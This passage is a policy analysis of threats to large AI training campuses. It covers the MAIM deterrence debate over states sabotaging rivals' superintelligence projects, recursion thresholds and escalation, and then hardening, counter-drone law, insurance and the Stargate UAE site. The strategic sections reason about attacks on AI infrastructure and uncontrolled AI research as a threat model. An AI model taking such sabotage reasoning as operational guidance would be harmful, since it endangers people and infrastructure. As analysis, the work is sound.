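The threatened attacks form an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage that slows a training run, to open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on AI infrastructure, and finally to wider hostilities that threaten a country's other assets. Starting with milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those steps are enough.

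Hendrycks and colleagues advise building data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians and be less likely to start a war. But Mueller notes that placing likely targets near civilians can make a threat to retaliate more believable, because an attack on those targets would look more likely to escalate. A remote campus may therefore be a more tempting target. Building near a city would put residents at risk, however, and the law of armed conflict forbids using civilians to shield a military objective.

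They also advise against fortifying data centers, comparing it to missile defence. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences, so each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation and had less reason to build more missiles.

### Whether a rival would feel threatened enough

James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even very advanced AI would enable a state to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all the rival's weapons at once, including those on submarines and mobile launchers, without being able to rehearse the operation. The rival could respond with decoys, random movements and control systems that have no outside connection. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI can still prevent its own conquest, so it has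 less reason to risk a war by attacking a data center.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They worry less about any particular weapon than about a rival that can invent and field new ones much faster than anyone else. They write that Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use such a system peacefully.

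Fearon's technical case is the more detailed of the two, but it protects a campus only if the rival's leaders believe it. Mueller says of the whole debate that what leaders expect from AI matters more than what it can do. Their expectations may be fairly calm at present. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that China might be content to let American companies arrive first and then copy them, in which case an attack would destroy the research it hoped to steal.

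### Whether it could detect the project in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would often misjudge each other's progress. They can count chips and photograph data centers, but neither reveals a better algorithm. Arnold cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Governments can also overestimate a rival's progress if they see a large campus and don't realize it is running a nationwide cloud service.

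False alarms are a serious problem when the real danger is rare. Suppose a genuine bid for superintelligence is under way in 2% of years, and intelligence agencies catch 90% of these bids but raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Correct alarms then occur in 1.8% of years and false ones in 4.9%, so a government that attacked at every alarm would hit a harmless project almost three times in four.

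It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks proposes "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems that do AI research with no human involvement. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that AI's share of the research rises smoothly, so a developer can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. By the time the developer has clearly crossed the threshold, there may be little time left to respond. Abecassis prefers a much earlier threshold, for example the concentration of computing capacity that frontier training requires. That would be far easier to monitor, but a giant campus would then be a violation in itself.

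Hendrycks and Khoja reply that there would be time to act, because most projections put the gap between recursion and superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested the threat. But a blackout is sudden and visible to everyone, while the automation of research inside a company is neither, so the comparison supports vague thresholds only for more obvious acts.

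Hendrycks and Khoja make a stronger point when they say that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. But MAIM makes the consequences of a mistake worse, because a government that has promised to sabotage its rival must act on a false alarm or lose credibility, while one that is merely worried can hold back. Inspections would help both kinds of government. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, but as Abecassis points out, a state needs good information before it can make that threat convincingly.

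### Whether sabotage would stop it

The size of frontier campuses supports the case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sites this large and hot are hard to build underground, and that defending them would take so much time and effort that the owner would fall behind. Mazarr counters that the AI industry as a whole is too big a target, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

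The disagreement is largely about how many sites an attacker would have to disable. If a frontier run needs one particular campus, stopping that campus stops the run. If the developer can continue at any of its five campuses, the attacker has to disable all of them. With an 80% chance of success at each, independent of the others, the chance of disabling all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

so an attacker who usually succeeds against one campus would usually fail against the company. Training one model across several distant campuses, which companies have so far done only below the frontier, would strengthen Mazarr's case further.

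Stopping a training run also does not end a project. MIRI notes that developers can restart from a checkpoint, so interference with training only delays them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises on AI races, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but Abecassis had not seen this halt development. Physical damage can stop a site for longer, as happened to Amazon in the Gulf, but an attacker who wanted to prevent superintelligence permanently would have to keep attacking.

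### Whether the threat would make states hold back

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected in a 2025 commentary for RAND that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having someone else destroy it, so it might as well try to complete it.

The scores that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use to describe a race show how much depends on this. If two states both hold back, each scores 3. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other 0, and if both race, each scores 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the case for racing, intend the numbers only as a ranking, but suppose they are real values. If sabotage stops a lone racer with probability s, and a stopped racer scores x, racing is worse than holding back when

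4(1 − s) + xs < 3, or s > 1/(4 − x)

If failure leaves the racer with nothing (x = 0), a chance of sabotage above 25% deters it. If failure leaves it with 2, the chance has to exceed 50%. But if a stopped racer is as well off as a state that never tried (x = 3), even certain sabotage gives it no reason to hold back. Rehman and his colleagues describe this last case.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a racer would lose more than its project. It would have to divert money from research to defence and would face mounting interference. Ignoring warnings would also reveal its intentions and justify harsher steps. All of these lower x in the formula. Abecassis doubts that the costs would be high enough for MAIM to work without attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Such attacks would deter more strongly but would be much harder to contain, which makes them the measures most likely to start a war.

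### Whether nuclear powers could contain the conflict

In the 2025 commentary, which Mazarr quotes, the three RAND researchers predicted that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They see the escalation ladder, and talks about what would trigger each step, as ways to make an existing temptation to attack less chaotic. That is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM created the danger, but governments might never act on the temptation if nobody prepared the plans and made the threats, and MAIM asks them to do both.

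Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, puts numbers on the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down:

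0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. For every three cases in which MAIM works as intended, there would be two in which a nuclear power refuses to yield after serious attacks on its territory. Some of these refusals might end in a standoff rather than a war. Delaney's percentages are personal judgements, but the 17% rests on the same judgements as the 25% and deserves equal weight.

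### The case for protection

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence held because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a tool of policy. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and each makes its own harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, likewise recommends a more resilient AI industry. It adds the means to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States could avoid disaster whichever country reached advanced AI first.

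They worry that an exposed campus tempts a rival to strike first in a crisis. Arnold describes how the fear of attack could escalate. Each government thinks the other will attack if it suspects a breakthrough, concludes it had better attack first, and knows the other is reasoning the same way.

This spiral is weaker than the nuclear comparison suggests. A first strike on missiles destroys the weapons that would hit back, but a strike on a data center leaves the victim's missiles, agents and hackers untouched. The attacker's own campuses would remain just as exposed, and the victim would now have a reason to hit them. Striking first makes most sense if the rival's AI is about to produce a decisive weapon or defence and the chance to stop it will soon be gone.

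Supporters of MAIM can also argue that exposure makes waiting safe. A government that is sure it could disable a campus next month has no need to do so today. If the campus will soon be impossible to disable, the government has to decide now, perhaps on poor evidence. Exposure therefore calms a rival that trusts its intelligence agencies to warn it in time, but a rival that expects to be surprised can't safely wait and will be tempted to attack the same campus.

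Plans to protect a campus can provoke an attack if a rival learns of them before the work is finished. Suppose stopping the campus is worth 100 to the rival, the expected harm from retaliation is 50, and the attack itself takes almost no resources. If an attack has an 80% chance of stopping the unprotected campus, the rival expects to gain 80 − 50 = 30. Once protection cuts that chance to 20%, the rival expects to lose 30. A rival that knows the work will take two years therefore has an incentive to attack within that time. Protection is safest when the owner builds it in from the start, during a period of low tension, and most dangerous when the owner adds it suddenly during a crisis.

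Mueller recommends reducing the vulnerabilities that might invite an attack but sees two drawbacks: the owner pays most of the cost up front, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. At most data centers, spare capacity and stronger buildings should alarm a rival much less than new missiles would, because they can't harm anyone else. But if the rival believes that a building contains a future superintelligence, fortifying it may alarm the rival a great deal, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja treat heavy fortification as a sign of hostile intent.

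### Making attackers identifiable

Gladstone AI aims to make attacks on campuses attributable, meaning that the victim can tell who was responsible, rather than to protect against every possible attack. If a site's defences defeat cheap and anonymous methods, a hostile state has to use methods that reveal its involvement, and the threat of retaliation can then deter it from attacking.

Suppose a rival values a six-month stoppage at $3 billion, and a cheap attack has a 10% chance of causing one. The attempt is then worth $300 million to the rival. If the rival has a 5% chance of being identified and punished, the punishment would have to cost it more than $6 billion to deter the attack. If the chance of punishment is 90%, about $333 million is enough. Better attribution therefore lets governments deter attacks with smaller threats, which are more believable because governments are more likely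 to carry them out.

Mueller expects attacks small enough to deny to do limited damage, which would ease the problem. Gladstone AI's estimate suggests that sites with no spare for a key part may be an exception. Attribution matters less to MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say the risk of sabotage can discourage a dangerous project even if its owner never learns who the saboteur was. But a victim who can't identify the saboteur may blame the wrong country, and the two sides can't negotiate de-escalation if one of them denies being involved.

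### What the strikes of 2026 add

The strikes by Iran, Russia and Ukraine support MAIM's claim that rivals could disable a project, but they provide much less evidence about deterrence. The attackers were already at war and hit sites that mostly ran cloud services, and none of them is known to have acted to stop a country from building superintelligence. They also didn't first demand that the owners halt an AI project, so the owners had no chance to avoid attack by complying.

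The exchange between Russia and Ukraine suggests that shared vulnerability may not restrain either side. Russia had large, exposed data centers when it intensified its strikes on Ukraine's in September, and Ukraine hit them within weeks. But both countries were in the fifth year of a full-scale war and already showing little restraint, so the United States and China might behave differently in peacetime. Ukraine also struck the data centers of a nuclear power without provoking a nuclear response. This is slight evidence against the view that any such strike would lead to nuclear war, though Ukraine had been hitting other targets inside Russia for years.

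Iran's threat to Stargate UAE is closer to what MAIM describes, because it named a giant AI campus in advance. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, report that Iran did not carry it out. Iran may have feared the response, doubted it could get through the defences, or never meant the threat seriously. The threat was also part of a wider conflict with the United States, and it set no limit on AI development for the campus's owners to obey.

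### Where the two camps agree

Hendrycks and colleagues aim the threat of sabotage at states. They treat terrorists as a separate problem, to be solved by keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from them. MAIM doesn't require that an ice storm or a few arsonists be able to shut down a campus. Mazarr and Mueller already want more resilience, so both sides can support protection against accidents and small groups.

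Governments also share an interest in knowing why a campus has stopped working. During a crisis, a government might mistake a frozen cooling loop for the first step in an enemy's escalation, or blame a foreign state for an attack by local extremists. The January outage at Abilene still has no public engineering explanation. This did little harm because the month was calm, but similar uncertainty could be dangerous during a crisis. Operators can reduce the risk of such mistakes by having fewer accidents and quickly establishing the cause of each.

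The agreement weakens when a state hires local criminals, because defences that stop an independent gang will also stop a hired one. A rival would then lose some of its mildest options and might turn to more violent ones. Delaney finds a similar conflict in computer security. People who favour MAIM have a reason to stop short of the highest level of protection, so that rivals can still see into a project and interfere with it without using missiles, while those who would rather see the United States win the race have strong reason to go further.

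## Protecting a campus: measures, cost and who pays

To harden a campus, an owner can try to keep hazards out, limit the damage if they get in, or shorten the repair. In the formula L = f × p × C, keeping hazards out lowers p, the chance that an event stops the site. Limiting damage and shortening repairs mostly lower C, the cost of a stoppage.

### Measures and the hazards they address

Fences, guards, cameras and locked doors are standard at large sites. Kleyman (2026) writes in *The New Front Line*, an article for the data center industry body AFCOM, that many operators regarded such security as important but not always strategic. Operators also run background checks on staff, because fences don't stop insiders. Open ground between the fence and the buildings slows intruders, weakens the effect of an explosion and reduces the fuel for a wildfire. Screens can hide outdoor equipment and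 shield it from flying debris, but enclosing coolers too tightly can cause overheating because they need open air. Flood walls, raised equipment and heated pipes protect only against weather.

To limit damage, designers leave gaps between buildings, put fire walls between transformers, and give each building its own power and cooling. This works whether a fire starts with a short circuit, lightning or a drone. It requires more land and equipment, and longer cables between chips that constantly exchange data. Ukraine's grid operator has built barriers and concrete shelters around transformers, which protect them from fragments and smaller drones but not from a direct hit by a large missile.

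Quick restoration depends mainly on spare equipment. In the earlier example of a damaged campus, a spare transformer cut the outage from 27.5 months to 8.5. Owners can reduce the cost of spares by sharing them. Suppose ten campuses each have a 2% chance of needing a transformer during the two years it takes to order a new one. If they share two spares, the chance that they will need a third is less than 0.1%, and they spend a fifth of what one spare each would cost. The transformers have to be interchangeable, though, and the calculation assumes independent failures, whereas one war or storm could damage three campuses at once.

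| Measure | Storms, heat and cold | Equipment faults | Intruders | Attack from the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fences, guards, staff checks | No | No | Yes | No |
| Weatherproofing | Yes | Little | No | Little |
| Separate buildings and supplies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Spare equipment stored elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Air defense | No | No | No | Yes |

Other things equal, a measure that works against several hazards reduces expected losses more than one that works against a single hazard. If storms, faults and sabotage each cost a campus $10 million a year on average, spare equipment that halves all three losses saves $15 million a year, while a fence that halves only the sabotage losses saves $5 million.

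Air defense is at the other extreme, since it is useless in years without an attack. Bisnow's *Iran's Data Center Drone Strikes Preview Peril Ahead For Big Tech* reports that the value of on-site anti-drone systems or bunker-like buildings depends on a site's location and how sensitive its work is. It quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, as saying that continuing to build in the Middle East might mean "missile defence on data centers".

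### Who may stop a drone

In the United States, the owner of a campus generally can't shoot down a drone that flies over it, because federal law treats drones as aircraft and prohibits destroying or seizing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that jamming a drone's signals can break communications law, and that taking control of it can break the main federal law against hacking. Even listening to its radio link may count as illegal surveillance.

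A private operator can look for drones with radar, cameras, infrared sensors and microphones. A July 2026 federal rule lists these as needing no special authority but doesn't mention radio receivers. In *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, the US Chamber of Commerce's response to the rule, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) argue that this omission could discourage companies from using receivers they have long relied on to find a drone's position and course. They want the government to confirm that companies may collect such data if they don't capture private communications.

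The power to bring down drones belongs to public authorities. Congress gave it to the Justice and Homeland Security departments in 2018, and the Defense and Energy departments also have it, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule*. The 2026 defense authorization act, signed into law in December 2025, extended it to state, local and tribal police and prison officers who complete federal training. These officers may use it to protect critical infrastructure, among other things. The extension expires at the end of 2031, according to the Federal Communications Commission.

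The July rule sets out how police may use the power. An officer can qualify to detect drones through an online course, but qualifying to stop them takes two weeks at an FBI centre in Alabama. By 1 July, 61 officers from 46 of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies had completed the training. Guarding one site around the clock takes about five people, so all 61 together could cover only about twelve sites. Contractors, including a campus's hired guards, can't qualify.

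Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that police must give 30 days' notice before an operation to stop drones and submit a plan a week ahead. These deadlines suit scheduled events better than surprise attacks, but critical infrastructure sites can get a standing plan that lasts up to a year. A campus owner who wants this protection therefore has to persuade the local police to train officers and keep them nearby.

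Senator Tom Cotton's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act*, introduced in April 2026, would give trained private operators some of these powers. The Homeland Security secretary would choose the sites, which would have to include nuclear plants and key substations, according to Venable's *FAA Releases Section 2209 Proposed Rule on Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026). The Daily Caller News Foundation's *GOP Rep Wants To Give America's Power Plants, Data Centers* reports that the House version could extend to data centers and would offer companies equipment grants.

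The FAA (2026), the federal aviation regulator, has proposed letting owners of critical sites apply for no-fly zones for drones, generally up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). A zone would not give the owner power to stop a drone. Its main benefit is that law-abiding pilots would stay away, so police could treat any remaining drone with more suspicion. Eligible sites would include power plants of at least 500 MW, substations of at least 500,000 volts (345,000 in Texas) and, under the communications criteria, data centers and internet exchange points that handle at least one terabit of traffic per second. A training campus might therefore qualify more easily through its power plant than as a data center. Every applicant would also have to show that losing the site would do serious regional or national harm.

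The FAA estimates that zones for more than 9,000 sites would cost $21 million to $31 million a year, or at most about $3,400 per site. The cost is low because the zones add no equipment to stop a drone. In November the Transportation Department announced a process for federal agencies to evaluate and deploy counter-drone technology together, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). Better coordination could make the existing powers more useful, but it would not fix the shortage of trained officers.

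### Whether data centers are critical infrastructure

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. A 2024 presidential memorandum lists 16 sectors, each with a lead federal agency, but neither AI nor data centers have their own. Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral, told a House subcommittee that data centers are part of the communications and information technology sectors. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the US has no single comprehensive set of rules for data centers.

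American Security Project proposed in June 2026 that AI data centers become the 17th critical infrastructure sector. The proposal would use the size threshold from a 2025 executive order on building permits, which covers data centers that add more than 100 MW of electricity demand for AI. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would lead the sector and publish minimum security standards, and a permanent group of agencies would study how data centers depend on power and water.

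Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, from another advocacy group, proposes a much broader AI sector that includes models, chip manufacturing and the services that deliver AI to users. It applies four tests that CISA developed for new sectors:

1. The assets provide a common function.
2. Disrupting them would have debilitating effects.
3. Existing rules don't adequately manage the risks.
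4. The sector would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

The tests are demanding. CISA proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy as possible sectors, but the 2024 memorandum left both out. Officials said space was already part of many other sectors and the risks to the bioeconomy weren't distinctive enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI has no regulator able to handle its risks and does face distinctive threats, such as stolen models and poisoned training data.

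Those threats are good reasons to protect models, but they have little bearing on storms, substation failures or drones, which endanger a campus much as they would a factory. The stronger argument for physical protection is that no single agency is responsible for it. Even so, a campus that only trains models may fail the second test, because the harm from a stoppage would come later, through delayed research or a lost lead over a rival. A campus that also runs models for public services would pass more easily.

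Designation would also do less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Both groups want it to bring AI under a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents to the government, but because the law concerns only that kind of incident, it might not produce the missing count of break-ins and damaged equipment. Designation by itself also doesn't fund a wall or a spare transformer. In ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026), technology company founder Matt Wyckhouse says the step makes sense but is "only the starting point". *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, 2026), an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also urges policymakers to consider physical protection as data centers spread.

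Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The government promised a team of officials to monitor threats, priority help from security agencies, and better coordination with the emergency services. The designation imposed no duties on operators, but a bill the government introduced in November 2025 would require larger data centres to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The clearest result is new regulation, and there is little public evidence that British sites can now withstand more damage. In *When data centres become targets*, Jabbour argues for designation elsewhere and notes that the EU already includes data centre companies in its main cybersecurity law.

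### Security rules for substations

NERC wrote CIP-014, the federal standard for the physical security of substations, after the Metcalf attack of 2013, and FERC approved it in 2014. It applies to companies that own or operate parts of the transmission network and starts with a screen for important stations. Every station at 500,000 volts or more needs further study. A lower-voltage station needs it if it connects to at least three other stations and its lines score more than 3,000 points in total. Each line of 200,000 to 299,000 volts scores 700 points, and each line of 300,000 to 499,000 volts scores 1,300.

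A station with one 345,000-volt line to each of three other stations scores 3,900 and needs study, but a station with only two such lines doesn't need it, even if a 1,000 MW campus depends on that station.

The owner must then determine whether losing the station could destabilise the wider grid, split it apart or start a chain of failures. If so, the owner must assess the threats to the station and write a security plan, which an outside reviewer checks. A substation that only lowers the voltage for one campus will usually fall outside these requirements, because losing it stops the campus but leaves the grid intact. In July 2026 the mid-Atlantic grid lost about 3,800 MW of data center load without significant reliability problems, so losing a single campus would rarely cause such failures. The standard may cover the utility's station at the other end of the line, which the campus also relies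 on.

After the attack in Moore County, North Carolina, FERC asked NERC whether the standard should cover more stations. In 2023, NERC advised against widening the criteria but recommended clearer rules for the studies. NERC's advice is reasonable if the aim is to prevent a regional blackout, but a campus owner who wants to avoid a local one has to pay for security that the standard doesn't require.

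### What protection costs

The campus owner normally pays for measures inside the fence. Utilities pay for their own substations and usually recover the money from electricity customers, though they may charge a campus directly for equipment built to serve it. Taxpayers fund the armed forces and much of the police. The 2026 defense act allows police to buy counter-drone equipment with certain federal grants.

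Few estimates of the total cost of protection have been published. American Security Project says the United States needs to spend an additional $2 billion on cyber and physical defenses for AI data centers by 2030. It doesn't break the figure down, and the only source it cites is a property adviser's guide to data center costs. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $600 billion by Epoch's rule of thumb. Two billion dollars is a third of one percent of that, or about $20 million per site. That could pay for better fences and some spare parts, but probably not for missile defense.

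Jabbour cites an average construction cost of $11.7 million per megawatt in the United States, close to the $12 million that Epoch AI allows for everything except servers and networking. If stronger buildings and separate supplies added 10% to construction costs, a 1,000 MW campus would cost about $1.2 billion more. That is only 3% of the campus's total cost. But if the extra work also delayed the opening by a month, the owner would lose more than $800 million of AI cloud revenue.

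### The limits of insurance

Property insurance covers physical damage and can also cover lost income. Several insurers usually share a large risk and limit what they will pay for one event. Full cover for a campus worth tens of billions of dollars would be very hard to find, so insurers and owners estimate the largest loss that one event could plausibly cause. If a fire at Abilene could destroy only one building, that loss would be about $3.9 billion, compared with the whole campus's cost of $31.2 billion. Separating buildings therefore makes a campus easier to insure. But if the owner buys $4 billion of cover and one event destroys the whole site, the owner has to bear the other $27 billion.

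Ordinary property policies exclude war. Insurers and policyholders can take years to settle whether an attack counts as war, especially if the attacker's government denies involvement. After a 2017 cyberattack that the US government blamed on Russia, insurers used such exclusions to refuse a $1.4 billion claim from the drug company Merck. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled the following year. The owner of a campus damaged by saboteurs hired by a foreign state could face a similar dispute.

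Terrorism is easier to insure in the United States. A 2002 law requires insurers to offer cover for it, and the government pays 80% of insured losses above each insurer's deductible. The Treasury must first certify the attack as terrorism, and it certified none in the program's first two decades. The program doesn't cover property damage in a war Congress has declared.

Owners can buy separate war insurance, but it costs more where the risk is higher. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the cost of insuring data centers in the Middle East has risen. In the hypothetical war-prone region described earlier, an insurer would have to charge at least 3% of a campus's value a year to cover its expected losses, or $1.2 billion for a $40 billion site. Insurance spreads these losses over time and between companies but doesn't reduce them. The insurer can also raise its price or withdraw at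 renewal, and the owner can't respond by moving the campus.

### When a measure pays for itself

A measure pays for itself if it reduces the expected yearly loss by more than it costs per year. If p and C are the values without the measure, p′ and C′ the values with it, and K its yearly cost, the condition is

f × (p × C − p′ × C′) > K

Suppose a spare main transformer costs $1 million a year to own. A 1,000 MW campus has a 1% chance each year of losing a transformer that carries a quarter of its power. Without a spare, that quarter stays down for two years, and with one it is down for a month. At AI cloud revenue of $10 billion a year, the spare saves

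0.01 × 0.25 × (2 − 1/12) × $10 billion ≈ $48 million a year

Even if only a tenth of that revenue were profit, the saving would be nearly five times the cost.

It is less clear whether the stronger buildings and separate supplies from the earlier estimate are worth the money. If they last twenty years, their $1.2 billion cost comes to $60 million a year before interest. To justify that for a $40 billion campus, they would have to cut the yearly chance of losing the whole site by 0.15 percentage points, prevent about 50 hours of outages a year, or do some of each.

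Under the invented figures used earlier, air defense fails this test at an American campus. The yearly chance of losing the campus to war is 0.05%, which gives an expected loss of $20 million a year. Even a perfect defense could save no more than that, so a system costing $100 million a year would lose money. In the more dangerous region, where the expected loss is $1.2 billion a year, the same system would pay for itself if it prevented even a tenth of the losses.

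Operators can therefore reasonably argue that missile defense is the government's job and that ordinary faults matter more. A private company can't legally shoot down even a small drone. In the United States, the expected loss from war is also well below the cost of faults at the hypothetical campus with no duplicated systems. That campus was down for 44 hours a year, which would cost $50 million to $60 million per gigawatt in AI cloud revenue.

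The same reply is much weaker for a campus in the Gulf, where Iran has already hit data centers. Operators also remain responsible for the measures that only they can take. A government can station a missile battery beside a finished campus, but it can't easily move the buildings further apart or supply the right spare transformer on the day one fails.

An operator's calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else. Engineers fixed Amazon's October 2025 outage in Virginia within hours, but Bisnow puts its worldwide cost at more than $1 billion, much of which fell on Amazon's customers and their users. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says that Pentagon networks use the same commercial computing and power supplies as industry. If S is the harm to others from a stoppage, a government should compare the cost of protection with the reduction in C + S, even though the owner cares mainly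 about its own loss, C.

For the American campus, a perfect defense costing $100 million a year would be worthwhile only if

0.0005 × ($40 billion + S) > $100 million

which requires S to be more than $160 billion. If the defense worked half the time, S would have to exceed $360 billion. Few people would put such a price on losing one cloud site for six months. Somebody who believes that a particular campus could decide a race to superintelligence might, though strategists who want rivals to be able to stop such a project would still object to defending it. A system that also protected a city or a military base would need less justification from the campus.

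Private spending on protection can also benefit the company more than the public. A stronger fence may send an attacker to a neighbouring site, while a shared stock of transformers helps whichever site loses one. Public money is therefore easier to justify for shared spares and police training than for one company's perimeter. If taxpayers pay to defend campuses in dangerous places, companies have less reason to avoid building there.

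## How risk affects where campuses are built

A developer can avoid some of the cost of protection by building in a safer place, but developers usually give hazard low priority when choosing a site. A campus needs a very large supply of electricity, available soon, along with buildable land, fibre-optic links, favourable taxes and local permission. Few places offer all of these, so companies often accept a known hazard to get them.

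### What developers look for

When OpenAI paused a planned British site in April 2026, it said it would go ahead once conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). When Meta announced its Louisiana campus in December 2024, it praised the area's infrastructure, dependable grid, business climate and local partners. Microsoft came closer to choosing a site based on hazards when it picked Atlanta for the city's resilient power supply, though it used much of that advantage to cut costs and open sooner.

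Developers now give more attention to local consent, since a refused permit is certain to stop a project and a hurricane is only a possibility. Days after the US midterm elections of November 2026, OpenAI announced a "community compact" and promised to change how it builds (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*).

Microsoft says in its annual reports that its data centers depend on permitted, buildable land, predictable energy, networking supplies and servers. It lists earthquakes, weather and attacks separately, as catastrophic events that could disrupt the whole company. Amazon listed extreme weather and armed hostilities as possible causes of interruption in its annual reports before Iran struck its Gulf sites. Companies write these warnings to cover almost any plausible loss, so a warning shows that a company knew about a hazard but not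 how much the hazard affected where it built.

Hazards get little weight partly because opening sooner is so valuable, as with Meta's tents. Opening a 1,000 MW campus a month sooner would bring in enough AI cloud revenue to offset an extra 0.4% yearly chance of losing a $40 billion campus over the chips' five-year life. After costs, the offset would be somewhat smaller. Few natural hazards in the United States are that likely to destroy a whole campus in a given year, while a poor grid connection can delay a project by years.

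### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates has had to reconsider a site because of war. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). That data center, called Stargate UAE, would cost about $30 billion. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. In exchange for advanced chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States.

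Iran struck Amazon's Gulf data centers in March 2026. In April its armed forces released a video that named the new Stargate UAE campus as a potential target and showed a map of the site, whose location was not publicly known. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed the location to Reuters.

Reuters reported the revised plan on 11 September, citing six unnamed people, including a US official and industry executives (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of one campus of 26 square kilometres. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, and some underground construction. They might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

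Two of the sources expected the first gigawatt to go ahead at the original site, with some protection against air attack, so the new plan would spread out only the remaining four gigawatts. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to being final or how it would affect costs and schedules. G42 neither confirmed nor denied the change, but told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the project's details for security and resilience.

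Construction has continued at the UAE–US AI campus. On 8 December 2026, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the first two buildings, which will provide 200 MW, were finished. Engineers were testing the equipment before it entered service, and contractors were preparing for the next phase. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, also reports that both buildings are finished. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that the first 200 MW would cost $7.6 billion, and that the full gigawatt would cost $37.9 billion and could be running by early 2028. The 2028 date is uncertain because Epoch AI's latest satellite image is from November 2025. If it is right, the value exposed at the site will grow fivefold in little more than a year.

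#### The missing lease

OpenAI was expected to use a fifth of the 5-gigawatt project, but it had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's page still lists OpenAI as the user. OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress" in the UAE but did not mention a lease.

The evidence that the war caused the delay is weak. OpenAI had also paused its project in Britain, which was not under missile attack, and Bloomberg reported that it had dropped an expansion at Abilene, Texas, after long talks about financing and its own changing needs. It was also cutting back its spending plans before selling shares to the public. The war may have given it another reason to wait. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips, in which case waiting costs OpenAI fairly little.

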